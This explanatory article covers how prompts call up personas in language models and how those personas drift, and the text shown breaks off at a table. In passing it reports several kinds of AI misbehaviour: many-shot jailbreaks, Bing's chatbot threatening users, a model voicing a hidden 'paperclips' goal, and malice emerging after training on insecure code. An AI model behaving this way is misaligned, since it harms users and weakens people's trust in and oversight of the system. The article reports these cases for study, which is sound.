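# How prompts call up a persona in a language model, and how the persona drifts as text is generated

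## What does it mean for a prompt to call up a character?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a passage of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the network again, repeating this to produce whole paragraphs. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way. Their output usually reads as if a particular person had written it, with opinions, a manner and some facts about themselves. Researchers call this recognisable pattern a persona. One network can produce many personas. The text it receives largely determines which one appears, and because its own output becomes part of that text, the persona can change as the writing goes on.

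Most chat products place a block of instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of the conversation. Suppose a user asks the model when it was born. If the system prompt describes a helpful AI assistant, the model will probably explain that an AI has no birthday, but if the prompt assigns it the role of John F. Kennedy, it will probably answer 1917. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, are the same in both cases, and only a sentence or two of the input differs.

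The effect also shows up in less theatrical settings. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* (2026) describes training an open model from Alibaba on facts from 2025, and also on the statement that the knowledge of "Qwen3" stops in October 2024. Asked about the 2025 facts, the model declined to answer, citing the cutoff, 2% of the time when the system prompt called it Claude, 5% when the prompt called it Qwen3, and 17% when the prompt also asked it to role-play Qwen3 as well as it could. The differences are small, but the weights contained the same facts in all three cases.

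### How a model writes

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Everything it can see when it predicts the next token is its context. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write the model as a conditional probability distribution,

P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ),

where w₁ … wₙ is the context and wₙ₊₁ is the next token. The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the context and repeats the calculation. The name for this is autoregressive generation.

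A chat is the same loop with turn-taking added. The system prompt, the user's messages and the model's replies form one long sequence, in which markers hidden from the user show whose turn it is. The network has no separate place to store its role, so a role that persists does so because of something in the sequence or the weights.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes what happens inside the network, which matters for later questions about where a persona might be located. The network converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads and updates this running vector, which is called the residual stream. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations, and the space of all possible activation vectors is its latent space. Certain directions in that space correspond to concepts, so how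 far a vector lies along a direction reflects how strongly the concept is represented at that point in the text.

Attention also gives layers the information they need from earlier tokens. For each token, every attention layer computes a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which holds the content, and stores both in the key-value cache. For a later token, the layer computes a query, compares it with the stored keys, and adds the values whose keys match best to that token's residual stream. When the model continues "Michael Jordan plays", for instance, attention carries information about "Michael" forward to "Jordan", other parts of the layers combine the two into a representation of the basketball player, and attention then carries the associated sport to "plays".

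Beckmann and Butlin calculate that in Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 tokens), each carrying 128 numbers. The network applies the same weights to every token, so a sentence the model wrote enters the cache in the same way as a sentence from the user.

### Base models and post-trained models

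Developers first train a network, called a base model, to predict text from a huge collection of books, web pages, code and conversations. A base model continues documents, so it will answer a question only if an answer is a likely continuation. People can still make it act as a rough assistant by prompting alone. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a 2021 recipe that placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request.

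Commercial developers also post-train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting its weights to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Afterward, the model has a default assistant persona that appears even when no prompt describes it.

Even after post-training, a model can still continue a prompt as a document instead of answering it as an assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, a post-trained model, a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat markers. The model continued the request as if it were part of a programmer's notebook file, including version numbers for the programming language, and wrote no poem. The default assistant therefore depends partly on cues in the context that a conversation with an assistant is under way.

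### Simulators and role-play

The most influential account of what a base model is comes from *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. It separates the simulator, the learned rule that predicts the next token from the text so far, from the simulacra, the characters and scenes that appear when the rule runs. At the time, people tended to describe GPT-3 either as an agent with its own goal or as an oracle, a machine for giving true answers. janus thought both descriptions confused the network with what its text describes.

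A foolish answer from a language model may tell us about the character that the prompt set up and little about what the network could produce under another prompt. Similarly, a student who fails an algebra exam obeys the laws of physics throughout, but nobody concludes that physics is weak at algebra. A character's goals don't belong to the network either. The same network can write both sides of a quarrel, and a character disappears without resistance when the scene moves elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* describes the characters as masks: one says it likes the user, a Darth Vader would threaten to destroy the user, and neither reply expresses an attitude of the network.

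Characters have some influence on what the simulator produces next, because their words become part of its input. In a LessWrong post, Dumas recalls janus's anecdote about stories written by base models. A character introduces a magic book, declares that whatever it contains will come true in the story, and writes in it. This works because the words are now in the context, and the text that follows tends to match them.

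Shanahan and colleagues recast janus's distinction in terms of role-play. On their account, the opening prompt describes a part, and the most likely continuation is what someone fitting that description would say. We can then say that the character "believes" or "wants" something without saying the same of the network. If a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup names France as the champions, it is playing a well-informed person from 2018, for whom the answer would be an honest mistake.

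Comparing the model to an actor is misleading in one way, because an actor usually has a script and has studied the part. Shanahan and colleagues prefer to compare it to an improviser, because the model never commits to one fully defined character. It maintains a range of possible characters, all consistent with the text so far, and each new stretch of text narrows the range. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chat model to think of an object, asks questions about it, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model sometimes names a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, which shows that it had not picked one at the start.

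They give no figures for how often this happens, and they note that a model can easily avoid it by writing its choice in hidden notes before it replies. Many current models write such notes, but the notes are tokens too, so the commitment is still in the text.

The paper also concludes that nothing lies behind the characters. With a dialogue agent, "it is role-play all the way down". On this view, a user who provokes threats or abuse has found another character that the training text supports, not a truer self. It is uncertain how strongly to take this claim. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, read it as denying that the network has mental states at all, but they add that Shanahan's later work suggests a milder reading, on which role-play is mainly a useful way to talk about these systems.

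### Persona selection

*Simulators* and the role-play paper mainly concern base models. Most people now talk to post-trained models, which seem to have a settled character, and Marks and colleagues try to explain where that character comes from. Berger and Dung call this explanation a mechanistic version of the simulator view because it makes claims about what happens inside the network as well as about how to describe the output.

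*The Persona Selection Model* gives the fullest statement of this view. In its account, pre-training gives the network a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about whether "the assistant" in a dialogue is helpful, rude, manipulative and so on. Each post-training example, an input x paired with a reply y, raises the weight of the hypotheses under which the assistant would answer x with y and lowers the weight of the others. The result is a posterior, a new set of probabilities concentrated around one sort of assistant. It still covers a range of possible assistants, and the text of a particular conversation narrows or shifts it further, so on this view a prompt is evidence about who is speaking.

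The best evidence that a model infers a character from behaviour comes from unexpected training results. Researchers trained a model to slip security flaws into code, and it began to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Others trained a model to use archaic names for birds, after which it could answer that the United States has 38 states. A network that infers character should generalise in these ways, because a person who sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious, and a person who uses those bird names is likely to be living in the nineteenth century. If the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, the broad malice does not appear, even though the code is the same. This also fits the explanation, since writing insecure code on request is weak evidence of a person's character.

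All of that concerns training, and prompts could have worked differently. Marks and colleagues connect the two by pointing to a finding that the same directions in a model's activations shift whether training data, a system prompt or examples in the context push it toward a trait such as sycophancy. They also explain many-shot jailbreaks this way. In these attacks, a user fills the context with examples of the assistant complying with harmful requests until the examples outweigh what post-training established.

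Proponents of this account do not claim that the assistant is one coherent persona across all contexts, or that the model always stays in character. For example, if a user asks the model to repeat the word "company" over and over, the output can eventually decay into text that resembles raw training data, with no assistant in it. Proponents also leave open whether the persona explains everything the model does. At one extreme, the network has aims of its own and uses the assistant as a mask. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the assistant but has no aims of its own. An intermediate possibility is a "router", a simple learned mechanism that switches between personas to serve an end that none of them has.

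### Does "simulation" misdescribe prediction?

One criticism is that the word "simulator" overstates what a base model does. *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* (Greenblatt, 2023) argues that a base model's predictions average over everyone who might have written the passage, rather than simulating any one speaker. Given the opening of a news story in which John McCain is tending bar at a seedy nightclub, the model Greenblatt tried identified the source as the satirical paper *The Onion* with fairly high confidence. It presumably could not have determined which of the paper's writers wrote the story, or when.

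A commenter replied that they read the essay as describing a distribution over possible worlds, which narrows as the prompt supplies more information, rather than one specific simulation. Greenblatt agreed with this reading but thought it didn't fit the usual meaning of "simulation" well. Another commenter defended the vocabulary because it distinguishes the network from the character. Talking only about "prediction" encourages people to imagine an agent whose goal is to predict well. The dispute is largely about words, but the correction is worth keeping. At least in a base model, a prompt selects a range of possible speakers rather than a single one.

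A related complaint concerns made-up facts. *You’re not a simulation, ’cause you’re hallucinating* gives examples in which a model, writing in the voices of characters known for their honesty, reviews films that do not exist. A faithful simulation of an honest person would admit to not having heard of the film. A text predictor is less likely to do so, because published reviews almost never open with such an admission. Both the character and the genre of the document constrain the next token, and in these examples the genre has the stronger effect.

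Greenblatt's other argument, which is more relevant to drift, is that good prediction does not guarantee good generation. If we added a token that never occurs in the training text to a model's vocabulary, and gave it a 1% probability at every step, the model's score on real text would worsen by only about 0.01 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information, and −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01). But if the model wrote 1,000 tokens of its own, the chance of the added token appearing at least once would be 0.99996. After that, the model could write anything without further penalty, because no training text contains the token.

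Real models have no such token. But a base model is trained to predict text that other people wrote, and this training does not directly test it on long stretches of its own output. Greenblatt suggests, without being sure, that the repetitive loops models often fall into are an example of this gap. A model that predicted perfectly would avoid the problem, since its output would have exactly the same distribution as the training text, but no real model is perfect. A persona could therefore drift over a long run of text because the text has become unlike anything the model learned from, rather than because of any inference about who is speaking.

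### Is the assistant just one character among many?

The other main objection is that the simulator picture fits base models but does not carry over to assistants such as Claude. In a 2026 Twitter exchange reported in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, the philosopher David Chalmers said that Claude does not role-play the assistant but "realizes the assistant". Jack Lindsey, one of the three who proposed the persona selection model, asked what Claude is doing when it writes John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript. It sounds odd to say that Claude "realizes" Kennedy. If the network handles Kennedy and the assistant in the same way, then the assistant is a role too, and Lindsey thinks much of the evidence suggests that the network does handle them alike.

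*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* sides more with Chalmers, arguing that the assistant persona describes the model more accurately than a character such as Kennedy does. Kennedy could telephone his wife or sign a cheque, but a model playing him cannot. If the Kennedy persona had access to a programming environment, it would soon get results that make no sense for a president in the 1960s. Its fluency in dozens of languages would also be evidence that it isn't Kennedy. The assistant persona meets far fewer contradictions because it describes itself as an AI that answers users and runs code, which is roughly true. Training that lets the model act and observe the results should therefore favour the assistant over Kennedy as a self-description, whatever the developers wrote in their specification. Some of the assistant's traits, such as the name Claude, would still be arbitrary.

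One commenter replied that a network may well encode the fact that it is a language model able to produce many personas, but that this does not rule out any particular persona as the one now speaking. The evidence from inside the networks is not decisive either. Marks and colleagues report that models use largely the same internal features for the assistant as for characters in stories. The counter-argument is that a man who comes to believe he is Jesus would presumably also keep using the same brain circuits, so the overlap is weaker evidence than it seems.

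Behaviour gives somewhat better evidence that post-training does more than select a character. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide which of two tasks to give Claude Sonnet 4.5. Heads means a probability puzzle, which the model tends to prefer, and tails means a plan for poisoning a city's water. They cut the message off just before the result and had the model complete it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, the post-trained model leaned toward its preferred outcome, while the base model behind it mostly stayed near 50%. A pure predictor of what users write should treat the coin as fair, so the assistant's preferences are influencing what the model writes as the user.

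Researchers tested whether a network merely predicts its character or is that character by training Qwen3 on about 20,000 invented documents. The documents said that Qwen3 holds some false belief, and also that the belief is false. If the network merely predicts its character, it should repeat the error when the system prompt names it as Qwen3 and avoid it when the system prompt names it as Claude. If the network is the character and cares about the truth, it should answer correctly under either name.

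With harmless errors about biochemistry, they mostly saw a moderate version of the first pattern, strongest when the system prompt asked for role-play. With dangerous errors, such as one about when a toxic gas can form, the model repeated the falsehood much less. When they put the documents in the context instead of training on them, it did not repeat the false belief at all. They concluded that the model is mostly well described as just being its persona, with some traits of the predictor. They tested only one model of modest size, with 16 questions per belief, and they concede that "You are Qwen3" may work as an instruction to act the part. Still, the result fits badly with the view that the network will voice any character the text describes, and post-training appears to have made some things hard to call up.

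People who think the assistant is privileged don't have to locate it in the model's weights. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers holds that users talk to a "quasi-agent" tied to the memory of one conversation. On that view too, the conversation's contents affect who is speaking.

### What is literal in "a region of latent space"

People often say that a prompt selects a region of latent space, and this is partly true. With the weights fixed, the prompt's tokens determine the activation vectors at every layer, and a different prompt produces different vectors. The differences between characters are regular enough to measure. Anthropic's *Assistant Axis*, a web summary of a study of these differences, describes a persona's vector as the pattern of activity that appears when a model adopts that persona. The study, *The Assistant Axis* (2026), concludes that post-training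 steers models toward a particular region of persona space (the few directions along which characters differ most) but "only loosely tethers them to it". Researchers can also change how a model presents itself by adding a vector to its activations, so these positions have some causal effect.

"Selects" is a metaphor. The network computes a next-token distribution, and a character is a pattern that people recognise in the result. The network has no list of personas and no step at which it chooses one. "Region" is also partly a metaphor, because the model never occupies a single place. Every token has its own vector at every layer, and the position of a persona is a summary, usually an average over many tokens and many replies. There is no sharp border between one persona, such as a pirate, and another, such as a poet. Having a position also doesn't mean that a whole character, with a biography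 and opinions, is stored there. Shanahan and colleagues expressly decline to say whether characters have any explicit representation inside the network, and measuring a direction for some trait is far from enough to show that they do.

### Two kinds of drift

Because the context keeps growing, the role can change without anyone asking for it. Shanahan and colleagues observed that the opening prompt is necessarily brief, and that the conversation will extend or overwrite its description of the character. As a result, the term "persona drift" is used for two different things.

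A persona can drift in two ways. In the first, an assigned role fades. For example, a system prompt asks for a gruff sea captain, and the first replies are gruff and nautical, but forty messages later the captain sounds like a courteous chatbot. In the second, no prompt has assigned a role, and the default assistant gives way to another character. In a famous case from February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for one user and threatened others. *The Assistant Axis* finds that this second kind of drift often occurs in conversations where the user presses the model to reflect on its own workings or is emotionally vulnerable.

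The distinction matters for measuring drift and for correcting it. A model that slips from playing a captain into sounding like a chatbot is moving toward the default assistant, while a chatbot that declares its love is moving away from it. The distance from the default would therefore shrink in the first case and grow in the second. A method that holds a model close to its default assistant could prevent the declarations of love but make the captain persona harder to sustain.

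## How can a prompt act as evidence about who is speaking?

A role can drift only if something in the text set it to begin with. The idea that a prompt is evidence about who is speaking can be written exactly, as a mixture over the possible speakers:

p(next text | prompt) = Σ p(next text | prompt, persona) × p(persona | prompt).

The sum runs over all personas. The term p(next text | prompt, persona) is the probability that a given persona would continue the prompt with that text, and p(persona | prompt) is the posterior probability that this persona is the speaker, given the prompt. The prediction is therefore an average of what every persona would write, weighted by how probable each persona is. If one persona has nearly all the weight, the output sounds like that persona. If several share it, regenerating a reply can produce a different speaker, just as the game of twenty questions can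 end with a different object.

Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

p(persona | prompt) = p(prompt | persona) × p(persona) / p(prompt).

The prior, p(persona), is the persona's probability before any text arrives. The likelihood, p(prompt | persona), is the probability that the persona would write exactly this prompt. Dividing by p(prompt), the sum of prior times likelihood over all personas, makes the posteriors add up to one.

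Here is an invented example. Suppose a model has only three personas, and the prompt is "The patient presented with acute chest pain".

| Persona | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00100 | 0.72 |
| Novelist | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.00030 | 0.22 |
| Forum poster | 0.80 | 0.0001 | 0.00008 | 0.06 |

The products add up to 0.00138, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The forum poster starts out 16 times as probable as the physician, but after one sentence the physician is about 12 times as probable. The likelihoods are far too high for a real sentence, but only their ratios affect the result. If the physician would write "radiating" next with probability 0.30, the novelist with 0.10 and the forum poster with 0.01, the mixture gives that word a probability of about 0.24, most of it from the physician.

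The same calculation is simpler in log-odds, where evidence adds up instead of multiplying. For any two personas A and B,

log-odds after the prompt = log [p(A) / p(B)] + log [p(prompt | A) / p(prompt | B)].

For the physician against the forum poster, the prior contributes ln(1/16) = −2.77 and the sentence contributes ln(200) = +5.30, for a total of +2.53, or odds of 12.5 to 1. Each further sentence adds another term, with its likelihoods calculated given the sentence before it, so many weak hints can shift the odds as much as one strong hint. If a novelist were 100 times as likely as a physician to write the second sentence, the physician's lead of 1.20 over the novelist would fall by 4.61, putting the novelist ahead by about 30 to 1.

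### Where the inference account came from

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) introduced this account to explain in-context learning rather than personas. GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, it gave "Polish" the highest probability after "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". Its developers had not trained it to learn from lists of examples. But biographies usually move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model that predicts them well has to work out what kind of document it is reading. Xie and colleagues call this hidden factor a concept, and argue that the examples identify a concept the model already learned in training.

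They proved a version of this under strong assumptions. Every training document comes from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step, and the document's concept θ sets the probabilities of those moves. The language model fits this distribution perfectly, and the concept behind the prompt, θ*, is among those in the training data. For a prompt with n examples, the evidence multiplies the prior of any rival concept θ, relative to θ*, by

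exp(n · rₙ(θ)), where rₙ(θ) = (1/n) log [p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*)].

If rₙ(θ) settles at a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, and only θ* survives.

Such prompts are unusual text, which makes the proof harder. A biography almost never jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so every join between two examples adds misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues showed that with enough examples the model's top answer becomes the best possible one, provided that each example's evidence about the concept outweighs the misleading evidence from the joins. When some concepts are too similar for this condition to hold, the remaining error still falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length of each example.

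To test the theory, they built an artificial dataset called GINC, with 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens drawn from five concepts. Small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older type, both learned to use examples in the prompt. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. The examples did not help when the training data contained a single concept or random transitions between tokens.

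Two of the results matter for personas. The transformer failed when the examples came from concepts absent from its training data, so in this setting a prompt could bring out concepts the model had already learned but could not add new ones. Reordering the same four examples also changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, which would not happen if each example were an independent piece of evidence. So even in a setting built to suit the theory, treating the prompt as a sum of independent evidence is only an approximation.

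### Choosing examples to bring out a persona

Choi and Li (2024), in *PICLe*, replaced concepts with personas and used the formula to decide which examples to put in a prompt. Bayes' rule can be rearranged as

p(persona | x) / p(persona) = p(x | persona) / p(x).

An example x multiplies a persona's probability by the ratio of p(x | persona), how likely that persona is to say x, to p(x), how likely the model is to say x in general. In the invented case above, the factor for the physician is 0.02 / 0.00138, or about 14.5, which raises the physician's probability from 0.05 to 0.72. The best examples therefore have the largest value of log p(x | persona) − log p(x). Choi and Li took the second term from the original model and estimated the first with a copy they had briefly trained on the persona's statements.

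They tested 99 personas, ranging from agreeableness to narcissism, by asking models whether a statement was something they would say. Without examples, a 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 gave the persona's answer 65.5% of the time. Three randomly chosen examples raised this to 79.7%, the three most similar to the question to 84.6%, and the three with the highest likelihood ratio to 88.1%. Choosing examples only for their probability under the original model gave 71.8%, worse than choosing at random. For a persona interested in literature, choosing by probability selected lines such as "Reading is an important part of my life", while the likelihood ratio favoured longer statements, including one about what books and poems mean. The account predicts this result, because a remark that almost anyone might make reveals little about the speaker.

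The ratio mattered less once Choi and Li restricted the choice to statements the persona would agree with. Picking three such statements at random gave 91.5%, and a version of the ratio method trained only on such statements gave 93.1%. Most of the improvement came from showing the model things the persona would say, and choosing carefully among them added little.

In the same test, three things the character might say were better evidence for Llama 2 than an instruction to assume the persona by name. With that instruction alone, the model scored 53.9%, which is lower than its score with no persona in the prompt. Adding a one-sentence description of the persona raised the score to 74.9%. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models may respond to instructions differently.

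### Examples and steering in one equation

If prompts work as the account claims, evidence should accumulate predictably as examples are added. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this with up to 128 examples, mainly on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They chose five personas that chat models rarely show unprompted: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. In each example, the assistant answered a yes-or-no question as the persona would, and each prompt ended with a new question. They measured the probability of the persona's answer to that question and averaged it over 100 random sets of examples.

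They also steered the model by adding a vector to its activations. To find the vector, they averaged the activations over each of two sets of inputs, one that fits the persona and one that does not, and took the difference. A multiplier m sets how strongly the vector pushes the model toward the persona, or away from it if m is negative.

Their formula for the log-odds of the persona against its absence is

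log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m.

Here b is the log-odds before any examples, N is the number of examples, γ sets how much they count, and a sets the effect of steering. The exponent 1 − α makes the evidence grow more slowly than N, because earlier studies found that the benefit of further examples falls off as a power law. The function p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)) converts the log-odds into a probability.

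This formula predicts a sudden change. Take invented values of b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. With 16 examples and no steering, the log-odds are −2 and the persona's answer has a probability of 12%. With 36 examples it is 50%, and with 64 it is 88%. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds moves the halfway point from 36 examples down to 16. In general, the halfway point is at

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α)).

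The formula fitted closely. For steering strengths that Bigelow and colleagues had left out when fitting it, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98, and 0.97 for the halfway points. Similar-sized models from Alibaba and Google gave almost the same results. The 70-billion-parameter Llama also fitted well, though it took on the personas after only a few examples. For traits that models already tend to show, such as an interest in science, the correlation fell to 0.87.

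These results are impressive, but the test is fairly narrow. The formula has four adjustable values and describes averages, not individual conversations. The left-out data came from the same personas at other steering strengths, so the fit shows that the curve has the right shape, but not that anyone could predict in advance how many examples a new persona would need. The questions also allow only two answers, so they measure patterns of agreement and disagreement, which are only a small part of a character.

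Bigelow and colleagues conclude that examples supply evidence while steering changes the prior, because a steering vector adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the prompt contains, just as a different prior would. The data support this addition, but a fixed amount of extra evidence would appear in the same place in the equation, so we cannot tell from the answers alone whether steering changes the prior or adds evidence. The addition also has limits, since very strong steering drove the answers to chance even after many examples, and steering had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model.

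If the formula is roughly right, though, a model can show almost no change over many exchanges and then switch persona within a few more. The formula gives a way to estimate how many exchanges a many-shot jailbreak needs to cause that switch.

### Working backwards from the posterior

If a prompt works by changing the posterior, we could choose the posterior we want and then look for a prompt that produces it. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a method. The motive is safety testing, where developers want to find prompts that bring out bad behaviour before users do but can't try every possible prompt.

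Posterior Prefix Tuning starts by running the model many times with no prompt. It estimates the hidden source that would have produced each long output, which gives a sample from the prior. The method then describes a random prompt by a set of adjustable probabilities, and reweights each sampled source by how likely it is to write such a prompt. It adjusts the probabilities until the favoured sources produce as much of the target behaviour as possible, then rounds the result to an actual prompt. Only the first step runs the model, so the same samples can be reused for any number of target behaviours.

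Baker and colleagues tried this on two small transformers trained on sequences of zeros and ones. One model's sequences came from biased coins and the other's from simple Markov chains. In one task, the prompt had to make the next four symbols form balanced brackets. For the Markov-chain model, one version of the method found the best possible six-symbol prompt on every run. With prompts of 50 symbols, no version scored above about 0.02, while a standard gradient-based search scored 0.61. Results on the other tasks were also mixed.

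They suggest that jailbreaks that get a model to adopt a persona work the same way, by shifting the posterior toward a character who would comply. Their experiments do not test this, because the models learned from data built to follow the mixture formula. They acknowledge that real transformers fit the formula "at best loosely".

### Does the network hold a distribution over personas?

Anyone can describe any text predictor as a mixture by defining the hidden sources however they like, so the mixture formula alone doesn't explain how a prompt can act as evidence about who is speaking. The account is a testable claim about the network only if the sources are recognisable personas and something inside the network tracks their weights.

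In toy models, the activations can represent how likely each possible source is to have produced the text. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences from a few hidden sources, such as three differently loaded dice. They could calculate the exact posterior, which is the probability of each source given the sequence so far. At most layers, the network's activations were close to a weighted average of three fixed vectors, one for each die, plus a part that depended on the latest roll. As rolls accumulated, the weights in this average closely followed the exact posterior. When Yan and colleagues changed the weights, the predictions moved toward the mixture that the new weights implied, so the network was using them.

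They then looked for the same pattern with personas in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Each prompt listed statements by one persona and ended with "Another statement about myself:". They expressed the activations at that point as a combination of three persona vectors, with coefficients that had to add up to one. The coefficient for the persona in the prompt rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 with 128 statements.

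Yan and colleagues call this resemblance to a posterior qualitative evidence, because nobody can calculate the correct posterior for a real model. They have not yet tested whether changing the coefficients changes what Llama writes. They also chose the three personas and forced the coefficients to sum to one, so the result doesn't show that the model itself divides the possibilities this way.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) offers behavioural evidence from text that a model had written in a role. The experiment measured each token's surprisal (how improbable it was according to the model) under two prompts, the role's own and a plain one. Under the role's prompt, surprisal was low from the start. Under the plain prompt, it was much higher for the opening tokens, but the average fell toward the role-prompt level over the next several dozen tokens. The paper speculates that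 this decline reflects a posterior over who is speaking, shifting away from the assistant and toward the role. However, a model that only adapted to the passage's vocabulary and style would probably show the same decline.

It is also unclear whether personas should be treated as discrete. *R²A* (2026) replaces the list of characters with a continuous "persona state" that captures how goals, principles and tendencies combine for the task at hand. A persona description in the prompt then affects the output only by changing this state. A continuous state suits the lack of sharp borders between characters. Bigelow and colleagues compared each persona only with its absence, so their results are compatible with either discrete or continuous personas.

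A more serious difficulty is that models can learn new patterns from a prompt as well as recognise familiar ones. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes skill recognition, in which a model uses examples to pick out a pattern from training, from skill learning, in which it works out a new pattern from the examples themselves. Yan and colleagues found both in their toy models. When the training data was varied enough, the networks handled unfamiliar sources by tracking statistics of the sequence, such as how often each face of the die had come up. They represented these statistics in directions almost at right angles to the vectors for familiar sources.

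A prompt can describe someone unlike anyone in the training data, and a detailed enough description may work partly through this second process. In that case, a mixture of ready-made personas would account for only part of the prompt's effect. The evidence so far suggests that real models behave as if they were weighing up possible speakers, at least when the speakers are familiar and the test is simple, but it does not yet show that they hold a distribution over whole characters.

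### What post-training does to the prior

On the inference account, the posterior from post-training becomes the prior for each new conversation, so a prompt must supply more evidence to bring out a character unlike the default assistant. Choi and Li's measurements of how far their chosen examples moved Llama 2's output from its usual distribution fit this account. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was 0.07 for agreeableness, 2.6 for psychopathy and 3.4 for narcissism.

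However, neither they nor Bigelow and colleagues compared the same model before and after post-training, so their results don't show how much of the resistance came from post-training. A base model might also assign a low probability to a speaker calling themselves a psychopath, since few people do.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows models across the stages of training. It finds that directions in the activations for character traits form early in pre-training and can still steer the finished assistant, and it concludes that post-training only tunes their "volume". This fits the idea that post-training reweights personas the model already learned, although steering a model along a direction doesn't measure its prior over personas.

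Characters learned in pretraining can still surface after post-training. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and began its reply for it with a private thought about being careful not to reveal "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", a goal familiar from stories about AI taking over the world. Marks and colleagues find it very implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. The inserted words imply a speaker with something to hide, and the model appears to have filled in the rest from fictional AIs. The answer it then gave the user was harmless.

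Facts learned in training can also change how a model responds to a name in the prompt. In another experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the claim that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but gave it no examples of Pangolin doing so. When a prompt later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, even though the prompt gave only the name.

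*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a result that is harder for the inference account to explain. Its models were trained only on third-person stories about human characters, which give no direct evidence about what the assistant is like, but the characters' traits could still transfer to the assistant. For example, if helpful, friendly characters in the stories talked about crows in response to some trigger, the assistant could come to do the same. The paper describes this as a form of pattern matching over the network's internal states.

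A defender of the inference account could reply that similar characters tend to share traits, so learning about one is indirect evidence about another. This reply would save the formula but make the account harder to refute. Almost any transfer of traits could count as inference unless someone specified in advance which characters the model treats as similar.

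## Where do personas sit inside the network?

The inference account describes how a prompt should change the probabilities of different speakers, but not what changes inside the network. Researchers can investigate this by having a model play many characters, recording its activations and comparing them. Much recent work of this kind builds on a map in *The Assistant Axis*, for which Christina Lu and four colleagues studied three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

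### Turning a character into a vector

Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to help draw up a list of 275 roles, from editors and gamers to ghosts, oracles and hives. They wrote five system prompts for each role and asked the same 240 questions under every prompt. Different characters should give different answers to these questions, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" This gave 1,200 answers per role, or 330,000 per model. They also collected 1,200 answers from each model as its ordinary self, with either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

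Models don't always play the part they are given, so a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, graded every answer from 0 to 3. A refusal scored 0, and an answer that declined the role but offered related help scored 1. An answer scored 2 if the model still called itself an AI but showed some of the role's traits, and 3 if it stayed fully in character. Lu and colleagues discarded the 0s and 1s, then computed separate vectors for the 2s and the 3s, provided each group had at least ten answers. "Robot" could produce one vector for "fully robot" and another for "somewhat robot", and each model had between 377 and 463 vectors in total.

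To compute a vector, they recorded the residual stream at the middle layer for every token of the accepted answers and took the average:

v(role) = average of h over all tokens in all accepted answers,

where h is the residual stream vector at one token. Since every role answered the same questions, the effects of any one question should largely cancel out when roles are compared, leaving mostly what the role itself contributes.

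Each vector contains several thousand numbers. To find the main differences among the roles, they used principal component analysis (PCA). The role vectors form a cloud of points, and the first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is most spread out. Formally, it is the vector w of length one that maximises the variance of

w · (v(role) − v̄),

where v̄ is the average of all the role vectors. The second component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. If a cloud had variances of 6, 3 and 1 along its three components, the first would explain 60% of the variance and the first two together 90%. PCA gives the components no names. Researchers interpret them by looking at which roles lie at either end.

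### What the map looks like

A few directions account for most of the differences between roles. It takes 4 components to explain 70% of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Lu and colleagues call the space formed by these directions persona space.

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
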